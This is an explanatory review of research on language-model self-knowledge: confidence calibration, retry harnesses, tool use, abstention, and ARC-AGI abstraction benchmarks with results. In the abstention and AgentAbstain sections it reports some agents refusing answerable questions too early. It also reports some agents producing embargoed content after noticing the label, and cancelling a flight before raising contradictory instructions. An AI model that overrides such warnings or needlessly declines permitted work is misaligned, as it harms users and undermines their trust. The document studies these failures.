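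Li and colleagues explain these reversals by tracking the model's confidence through each attempt. After reinforcement learning, confidence started at almost the same level in right and wrong attempts and diverged only after the model had settled on an approach. After on-policy distillation, confidence was higher in right attempts early on but higher in wrong ones later. Averaging over the whole attempt mixes the informative part with the misleading one. For example, if right attempts score 2.0 throughout and wrong ones score 1.6 in the first half and 2.6 in the second, the wrong attempts average 2.1 and rank higher, although the first half alone would rank the right attempts higher.

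PosConf, the method Li and colleagues propose, uses confidence only from the part of an attempt where it is informative. For choosing among finished attempts, that is the last 40% of the attempt for models trained by reinforcement learning and the first 60% for models trained by on-policy distillation. With PosConf, the best result for the reinforcement-learning model rose slightly, from 62.8% to 63.5%. The distilled model's result in a vote among the most confident tenth of its attempts rose from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% it reached when every attempt was counted.

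The researchers chose these parts by looking at AIME 2024, one of the four test sets, which could have made the method look better than it is. That doesn't seem to have happened with reinforcement learning, where accuracy in the vote among the top tenth fell on AIME 2024 and rose on AIME 2025. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only mathematics and one small base model, so the informative parts may be elsewhere in other models.

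### Confidence before thinking and after it

A model can be a good judge at one stage and a poor one at another partly because the stages pose different questions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two probabilities as

$$p_{\text{before}}=P(\text{right}\mid\text{question}),\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(\text{right}\mid\text{question, reasoning, answer}).$$

A model's confidence before it answers estimates the chance that it will solve the problem, while its confidence afterwards estimates the chance that the answer it has just given is right. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, its ideal confidence before each attempt is 75%. Afterwards, it should ideally be close to 100% for the six right answers and close to zero for the two wrong ones.

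The average of those later values is again 75%. Thinking should raise any perfectly calibrated model's confidence on some attempts and lower it on others without changing the average. If a model's confidence rises on average between the two points, at least one of its estimates is miscalibrated. This check avoids a problem with comparing a model that thinks briefly to one that thinks at length, which is that their accuracy also differs.

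Finlay and colleagues trained models to state both numbers. They rewarded the models for matching the first number to the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second to whether that particular answer was right. On mathematics problems, the second number from their 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that trained a single estimate. The model's accuracy was 78.0%, about a point below that of a model trained only to give right answers. On questions from outside mathematics, thinking changed this model's confidence in the right direction, but only slightly, raising it by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

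Finlay and colleagues swapped the rewards to test whether the matching mattered. On mathematics, the ECE of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 0.022 to 0.087. The smaller model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics with the rewards swapped (0.024), but worse on all three other sets, with its ECE rising from 0.082 to 0.128 on trivia. The other sets are the fairer test, because the researchers used the mathematics test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

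### What decides whether thinking helps

Thinking longer can improve a model's judgement of its own answers only if it turns up something that separates right answers from wrong ones. Two methods that give different results are a warning, and so is a rival answer that the model can't rule out. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model answered "Cleisthenes" to a trivia question, became less confident when it considered Pericles, and regained confidence after rejecting him. If a model never learned a date, more reasoning would probably produce only a longer defence of a guess. Looking the date up would help more.

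A user deciding whether to trust an answer should therefore care more about whether the model tested alternatives than about how long it thought. For developers, agreement between separate attempts is usually a better guide after reasoning than the probability of the final answer, although it takes several times as much computation. If they use token probabilities from within the reasoning, they first have to find out where in the text those are informative for that model.

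Most of these experiments used open models with at most about 32 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' advantage in calibration grew with model size, which suggests that larger models may also benefit, but none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

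## Do models act on what they know about themselves?

A model that doubts its answer could think longer, check its work, ask for missing information, use a tool or decline to answer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined the first of these responses in nine models. Each model attempted 100 problems involving text, code or images. Before working on a problem, it rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt that it knew the answer. Afterwards it rated how likely its answer was to be right. In most models, accuracy rose with both ratings, but the length of the reasoning had no consistent relationship with them. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more.

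The second rating came after the reasoning and couldn't have influenced its length, so only the first is relevant to control. The tendency of Anthropic's models was also sensible, and more thinking isn't the right response to every doubt.

### Thinking too long and giving up too soon

According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), reasoning length matters mainly on questions that a model can solve only some of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost any length, and stayed low on the hardest ones. A model that controlled its reasoning well would therefore save extra effort for problems it has a chance of solving, instead of thinking longer the less confident it was.

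Reasoning models often allocate their effort badly. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes very long chains of thought on simple problems and too little reasoning on complex ones. On trivial problems, a reasoning model may write tens or even hundreds of times as much as an ordinary model, with hardly any gain in accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On simple problems such as date arithmetic, reasoning mainly helped models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters. It made almost no difference to recalling facts.

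On hard problems, a model may drop a promising idea too early, which researchers call underthinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which models wrote more than three times as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, and switched between ideas about five times as often. The switching may have caused the errors, but harder problems could also have caused both.

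Training can change how long a model reasons about different problems. The model in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) learned to write its shortest reasoning chains for easy problems and its longest for hard ones. But a problem counted as hard when both this model and a comparison model got it wrong, so the longest chains all ended in wrong answers.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a model as the shortest stretch of reasoning after which the model can give the right answer. Any further reasoning is redundant, or harmful if the model switches to a wrong answer. A researcher with the correct answer can find this point afterwards, but during ordinary use the model or its software has to guess where it is.

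### A harness that acts on doubt

Cao and colleagues built a harness that decides when the model should try again:

1. The model reads the problem and gives its first rating, with a short reason.
2. It solves the problem, rates its answer and explains any doubts.
3. A decision rule converts the two ratings into a probability that the answer is right. If this is high enough, the harness returns the answer.
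4. Otherwise, the model tries again with a different method. It sees its earlier answers, ratings and doubts, but not its earlier reasoning, which could draw it back into the same mistake.
5. After at most four attempts, a separate verifier reads them in random order and picks one. It can't write a new answer.

The decision rule is necessary because the same rating means different things from different models. Gemini 3 Flash's first rating separated its right answers from its wrong ones well (AUROC 0.82), but it was far from the model's actual accuracy (ECE 0.47). The researchers therefore fitted a separate rule for each model, using that model's results on the 100 problems from the first experiment.

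They then tested the harness on 1,859 other questions, which covered expert knowledge, programming and images. The model was always Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Right | At least one attempt right | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | – | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Criticise and revise | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Continue with "Wait" | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
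| Four attempts, scoring model chooses | 49.8% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model reads all and answers | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness did better than the best four-attempt method at little more than half the cost. It produced a right answer on slightly more questions, and it returned a right answer in 91% of those cases, compared with 89% for the four-attempt method. Revision, which had made the models of 2023 worse, now helped. On a small budget, revision was better value than the harness, because each extra percentage point cost about 4 cents a question, compared with 6 cents.

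Most of the gain came from problems where the model was less confident in its first answer. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% where the rating after the first attempt was low, and from 36% to 55% where it was in the middle. Where the rating was high, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, so the harness did not reduce confident mistakes.

The verifier in the last step isn't given the ratings. The ratings vary widely between problems, with a standard deviation of 0.27, but very little between attempts at the same problem, where it is typically 0.05. If four attempts get ratings of 0.62, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.66, the harness can use them to identify the problem as difficult but not to pick out the right attempt. On a sample of 100 test questions, choosing the highest-rated attempt gave the right answer 44% of the time, the same as making a single attempt.

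On that sample, the full harness got 47% right. A version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7%, and one that showed the model its earlier reasoning got 40%. The margin of error for the full harness is about ten points either way, so these differences could be due to chance, and the value of the rest of the design is uncertain. The decisions to stop are better evidence that the ratings matter. When the harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when it stopped at random.

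Cao and colleagues ran the harness only on Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed all their tests of ranking and calibration. Gemma 4's first rating ranked its answers barely better than chance, so a decision rule could gain little from it. Most of the other models' ratings ranked answers well but were badly calibrated. A fitted rule can correct bad calibration, so the harness might work for those models too.

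### Stopping or discarding reasoning

Software can also act on confidence while the model is still reasoning. DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, makes up to 512 attempts at a problem and stops the low-confidence ones early. It calculates confidence from token probabilities over a moving window of 2,048 tokens, so that a brief drop isn't averaged away in a long text. It runs the first 16 attempts to the end and uses them to set a threshold. In the strict version, the threshold is high enough that only the most confident tenth of those attempts stay above it throughout. DeepConf cuts off any later attempt that falls below the threshold, then chooses an answer by a vote among the remaining attempts, weighted by confidence.

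On the AIME 2025 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B from 97.1% to 97.9% with 85% fewer tokens than an ordinary vote among 512 attempts. The accuracy of the smaller DeepSeek-8B rose from 86.7% to 92.5% on AIME 2024 with 78% fewer tokens. But in another competition, filtering lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9% when the vote counted only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to overconfidence on problems that the model gets wrong. As the previous section showed, training also affects where in an attempt the model's confidence is informative.

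To shorten a single line of reasoning, software has to recognise when the model has settled on an answer. One confident moment is a poor sign of this, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*. When they stopped a small model on the basis of its confidence at a single step, it got 44% of hard mathematics problems right, compared with 55% after full reasoning. Their method, TRACE, asks for a provisional answer after every step and gives each answer $a$ a score based on the last $k$ steps:

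$$S(a)=\alpha\,\frac{n_a}{k}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar c_a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of those steps that gave the answer, $\bar c_a$ is the average confidence in it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Reasoning ends when a score passes a threshold. With $k=5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, an answer that has appeared once with 98% confidence scores 0.59. One that has appeared four times with an average confidence of 90% scores 0.85.

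On mathematics problems, TRACE reduced token use by 21% to 30%, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points, so some of the reasoning it cut off would still have corrected mistakes.

### Deciding when to use a tool

A model that can't answer unaided may be able to search, calculate or run code. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that models tend to use tools whenever they have them, even on tasks they could easily do without help. Prompts that discouraged tools reduced their use on every kind of task, including hard ones that needed them. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when only irrelevant tools were available, leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and the error rate reached 37.5% among open models.

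One model may need a tool for a sum that another can do reliably without one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines the need for a tool by what each model can do without one, and uses probes to look for a sign of that need in the model's activations. The "knowing-doing gap" is the mismatch between this internal sign and the model's tool calls.

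Training may narrow the gap. *Act Wisely* (2026) presents Metis, a model trained with a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. In one example, Metis answers a question about an image without calling a tool. In another, it runs code to enlarge part of a chart where the curves overlap. These examples show the intended behaviour, but not how often it occurs.

### Declining to answer

Some questions can't be answered as asked. If a user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail, and others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or have no known answer.

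One study found that two reasoning models were on average 24% worse at declining unanswerable questions than the ordinary models they were trained from, even in mathematics and science. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its answers to solvable problems but did not make it decline unsolvable ones more often. On one dataset, it declined them less often. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

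The reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out, and models sometimes invented the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't. A likely cause is training that rewards only right answers, which encourages guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared training checkpoints of one open model and found that it got worse at declining after that stage. A system prompt describing when to decline helped both kinds of model do so without causing many more needless refusals. This fits a failure of control, although the prompt also told the models what to look for.

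A model needs to understand the question, not itself, to notice that the dog's weight is missing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence about self-knowledge, showing that Gemma 27B's confidence predicted whether it would decline to answer. Without instructions, it generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. It declined more often when the researchers told it to apply a higher threshold. So this model acts on its confidence, but by default it answers even when the risk of error is high.

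Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test on Arctic science. Two versions of ChatGPT 5.6 declined at most 0.2% of the time, Gemini models about 6%, Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. The researchers then replaced the right option with another wrong one, so that declining was the only good response. On average, the models declined just five percentage points more often. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. So the large differences between models seem to reflect their general willingness to answer more than their ability to tell when no option is right.

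A cautious model can still be the better choice. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about satellite images. On 41 answerable questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra declined 59% of the time, and 98% of its answers were right. GPT-6 Sol declined 8% of the time, and 78% of its answers were right. For every 100 attempts, Astra gave about 41 right answers and one wrong one, while Sol gave 72 right and 20 wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, Sol wins by 52 points to 40. If a wrong answer loses three points, Astra wins by 38 to 12.

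But Astra often declined questions too early. When it declined questions that involved recognising something, it had usually made only two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't seem to decline much more or less often at higher effort settings. Figures from Artificial Analysis imply that refusals and partial answers together make up 9% to 10% of its responses at each of the three highest settings.

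### Going ahead despite a warning

An agent may discover only halfway through a task that it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a sound task and a version with a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. An agent passes if it carries out the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the flawed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

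The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models completed 81% of the sound tasks but handled only 59% of the flawed ones correctly. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output. The agents may have overlooked some of these signs, but they noticed others. GPT-5.4 repeated the label "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which was too late for the warning to help.

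### Does control by software count?

In Cao and colleagues' harness, the model supplies the ratings and software decides how to act on them. On one view this is metacognition, because the system as a whole monitors and regulates its own work. Nelson and Narens's framework doesn't specify what its two levels are made of. People also use outside controls to check their own work, as a pilot does when she works through a checklist before take-off.

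On the other view, the model has only the monitoring half of metacognition. Left alone, it may rate an answer at 0.4 and submit it anyway. The decision rule also relies on how often the model's answers were right at such ratings on 100 marked problems, which the model doesn't know. A pilot understands why she has a checklist and can choose to use it, but the model doesn't control whether the harness retries. Liu and colleagues likewise call the probe that improved tool decisions an external intervention. They also report that models are poor at dividing limited effort among several problems and at deciding when to move on.

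The distinction hardly matters to someone buying a finished product, but it matters to researchers comparing models, because a better harness could make a model look more self-aware than it is. Researchers can check for this by removing the harness and seeing whether the behaviour remains. Without its harness, Sonnet 4.6 would lose the fitted rule that determines when it retries. Metis is more likely to have control of its own, because training built its decisions about tools into its weights.

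## How do you test whether a model has found the rule?

Abstraction is hard to test because a model may get the right answer from memory or from a different rule that happens to give the same result.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most tests of AI measured skill rather than intelligence. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on his tests, he thought developers could beat the benchmarks of the time with enough scale and no real understanding. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has encountered before, the knowledge it started with, and the experience it needed.

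Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. They would do equally well in a tournament, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided that neither knew a similar game beforehand. A high score on a familiar task likewise doesn't show how efficiently a model learns, because a developer can raise the score by adding training examples or programming in the solution.

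A fair test therefore has to control both prior knowledge and experience. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that an object moves as a unit. Each puzzle usually has three to five example pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver has two tries. The organisers keep some puzzles private for official scoring.

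### A small puzzle with two solutions

Here is an invented puzzle of this kind, simpler than most:

| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | a blue shape of five cells and a red shape of two | only the blue shape |
| Example 2 | a blue shape of four cells and a green shape of three | only the blue shape |
| Test | a blue shape of two cells and a red shape of six | ? |

"Keep the largest shape" and "keep the blue shape" both fit the two examples, but on the test grid the first rule leaves the red shape and the second leaves the blue one. A careful designer would add a third example, with a large green shape and a small blue one, to show which rule is correct.

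If the blue shape on the test grid were also the largest, both rules would produce the right grid, and you couldn't tell from the score which one the solver had used. A solver that thought of both rules could also use its two tries to submit one answer for each, and get full credit without deciding between them.

### Harder puzzles, and puzzles that become familiar

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one rule. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the test, describes four additions to the same format:

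- Several rules apply at once and often affect each other.
- A rule applies repeatedly, and each step depends on the result of the one before.
- Something else in the grid determines how, or whether, the rule applies.
- Some shapes serve as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the puzzle. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

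*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles refers to people collectively. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, and that about 75% of those who attempted a given puzzle solved it.

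Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising their answers, but it can still train on similar puzzles. A developer could have a model generate millions of them, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Some of the practice puzzles would then closely resemble the private ones. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as grids of numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. These are the usual ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

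This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising for a popular public test. It doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice. But by Chollet's definition, the same score means less when the solver has had more experience, and outsiders don't know how much these models have had.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In its prompt, the foundation tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

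The test targets four abilities. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to try the controls and see what happens (exploration), work out how the patrols move (modelling), decide what would count as winning (goal-setting), and find a safe route, changing it if a guard does something unexpected (planning and execution). Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that a player may pass it by luck, while later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

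The score depends on the number of actions, so that a system can't do well by trying everything. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for level $l$ as

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2}\right),$$

where $a_l$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h_l$ is the number a typical person took. That person is the median player among those who completed the level on first meeting the game. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the AI completes the first $k$, the score is

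$$G=\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\,S_1+2\,S_2+\dots+k\,S_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right),$$

so later levels count for more, and fast play on early levels can't make up for missing the last ones. The final score is the average over all games. These are some results for a game with five levels:

| What the AI does | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes all five levels with as many actions as the typical person | 100% |
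| Completes the first four with half as many actions | 66.7% |
| Completes the first three with as many actions | 40% |
| Completes all five with twice as many actions | 25% |

The last two rows show that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a failure to find the rules. The AI that completed every level must have worked out more of the game than the one that got stuck after the third, but it scores lower because it needed more moves. This follows from Chollet's definition, which rewards learning from little experience. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score measures how much interaction with the game a system needs, not how much computation.

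An AI's score also depends on which person it is compared with. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level and later changed to the median. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, an AI that took 40 would score 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

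A harness can also supply part of the solution. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying three other public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the harness contained its designers' strategies, which suited some games and not others. It therefore excludes harnesses made for the test from its official results. It now reports scores with two general harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

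### Six uses of one rule

A person who has understood "keep the largest shape" can do more than complete one test grid. She can explain the rule, spot a grid that breaks it and make up a new example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can do the same with the puzzles they solve. They took the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and added five tests to the usual one:

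- **Definition:** state the rule as a Python program, which has to work on hundreds of new grids.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes.
- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing it too much.
- **Inversion:** given an output grid, produce an input that would lead to it.

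For every puzzle, one program generates new examples and another applies the intended rule, so software can grade all the answers. Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, which they judged to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, and they ran everything twice.

| Model | Training puzzles: right grid | Training puzzles: passed all five other tests | New puzzles: right grid | New puzzles: passed all five other tests |
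|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

The extra tests separate models that score about the same on the usual one. Gemini and Claude produced the right grid about equally often, but Gemini passed all five other tests on 21 percentage points more of the training puzzles. Kimi scored lowest on the usual test but did as well as Claude on the others.

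The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Some of it is expected, because passing all five tests is harder than passing one. Gemini passed the individual tests on 76% to 88% of the training puzzles. If its successes had been independent, it would have passed all five on 40% of them. It actually passed all five on 58%, because a puzzle that is easy in one test tends to be easy in the others.

Some of the failures also come from unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 training puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. Beger and colleagues then retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Giving each of the five tests once exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% when a single typical test was given five times. So testing different uses of a rule reveals more, but repeating one test would also have exposed most of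 these failures.

Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right and its answer on another test was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time on the training puzzles. Low agreement is expected in these cases, because a correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer. A more informative measure is how often a model went wrong on another test after writing a correct program. From the study's counts, GPT-5.4 did so in 18% of its attempts to make up a new pair and 13% of its attempts at inversion, but in only 3% of its judgements of individual pairs. Each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't look at its program. It may have failed to find the rule the second time, rather than knowing the rule and failing to apply it.

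The kinds of mistakes that models overlook are more revealing. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids made by people, either while trying to solve the puzzle or as deliberately tempting errors. It accepted at most 3% of the grids that software had corrupted in various ways. A random change of colour breaks almost any rule, whereas a person's mistake often follows a related rule, such as keeping the blue shape instead of the largest one. Accepting such a mistake suggests that the model has only a rough idea of the rule.

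But some of the "mistakes" may be defensible, because several rules can fit the same examples. In one puzzle, each of three rows has a grey cell whose position determines the colour of the row. An earlier set of programs for generating examples extended this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That fits the original examples, but a solver would have had no reason to expect it. When Beger and colleagues graded the models' programs on this broader set, only about 3% passed, so they used a set that stays close to the original puzzles. The result of any such test depends on how far its designers think the rule should extend.

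The low scores on the new puzzles have more than one possible cause. These puzzles are harder than the training puzzles, which at least some of the models had seen in training, so the experiment can't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, which may have lowered their scores. There is no human score for comparison. At least one team member other than the author solved each new puzzle in the usual way, but nobody measured how many people would pass all five of the other tests, and many people who understand a rule couldn't write it in Python.

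### Asking for the rule in words

ConceptARC, a set of 480 relatively simple puzzles, is well suited to testing whether a solver has found the rule because it varies one basic concept at a time, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". A solver that has grasped "inside" should solve all the puzzles about it, while one that relies on an accidental feature will fail when that feature changes. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of the puzzles.

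In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger and colleagues gave ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to give both the output grid and the rule, and the researchers classified the models' rules and people's rules by hand. The models sometimes gave a correct grid with a rule based on an unintended shortcut. In other cases, a model found a plausible rule but failed to apply it.

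The main problem depended on how the models received the puzzle. When the grids came as text, the models often got the answer right, but their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did. When the grids came as images, the models got far fewer answers right, although many of their rules were suitable. Scoring only the answer grids would therefore overrate the models' grasp of the concepts with text and underrate it with images.

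Text can offer shortcuts that a picture doesn't. If the invented puzzle above were written as numbers, with blue as 1, red as 2 and green as 3, the rule "keep the shape with the lowest number" would also fit both examples, though a person looking at colours would never consider it.

A stated rule doesn't prove how the model reached its answer either. A model could find an answer one way and then write down a rule that fits it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition. A program is better evidence in one respect, because researchers can run it on new grids to see whether it works. But a working program shows only that the model can produce the rule, not that it used the rule to fill in the test grid.

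### Analogies in letters and grids

Analogy puzzles also test abstraction. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "xyz" change to? The obvious rule, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, fails because nothing follows z. Someone who notices that "xyz" mirrors "abc" at the opposite end of the alphabet may answer "wyz", replacing x with the letter before it.

Since ordinary letter puzzles may be in a model's training data, researchers have also used altered alphabets. Suppose the alphabet begins d, q, a, m, t, b, f. If "dqa" changes to "dqm", then "mtb" should change to "mtf". A solver that still uses the usual alphabet would answer "mtc".

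Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on these letter puzzles and other analogies. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that GPT models did much worse with altered alphabets, while people did about as well as before, and concluded that the models' ability was not general. Webb's group replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when allowed to run code. So even an unfamiliar version of a test can fail to isolate abstraction, because it may add a difficulty unrelated to finding the rule.

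Later tests require more distant analogies. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents 200 grid puzzles based on familiar objects and events. In one, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. The ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the resulting cold water fills as many cells as the ice and hot water did together. A solver who recognises the melting immediately knows most of the rule.

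Eighty undergraduates and four models from late 2025 attempted the puzzles. The undergraduates had one try per puzzle, and 58% of their answers were right. GPT-5.2 solved 48% of the puzzles and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7%, although they got credit if any of twelve attempts was right. These figures count an answer as wrong if one cell is wrong. When Chen and colleagues allowed small errors, the undergraduates reached 69% and GPT-5.2 reached 51%.

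Chen and colleagues also asked what the grids represented. People who named a suitable analogy were more likely to get the answer right, though the correlation was only 0.39. Among the models, the clearest contrast was in puzzles about pulleys. Gemini 3 Pro always recognised the pulleys and got 67% of the answers right, while GPT-5.2 never recognised them and got none right.

Solvers don't always need to recognise the analogy, however. One puzzle represents Kepler's second law, by which the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A solver who has never heard of the law can still notice that the number of purple cells stays the same and fill in the grid, but someone who is very good at spotting analogies may fail because she doesn't know the law. ARCANA therefore tests knowledge of the world together with abstraction, a mixture that Chollet designed his puzzles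 to avoid.

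## How well do current models find hidden rules, and what do longer thinking and memory add?

Language models made almost no progress on Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for four years. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the hidden puzzles, according to a statement by Chollet quoted by Willison (2024). With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that there were 100 hidden puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues put the cost at $4,500 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it.

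About a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of this 390-fold saving to making fewer attempts in parallel. Scores on all three versions of the test have since risen quickly:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, most computation | 87.5% | – | – | – |
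| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
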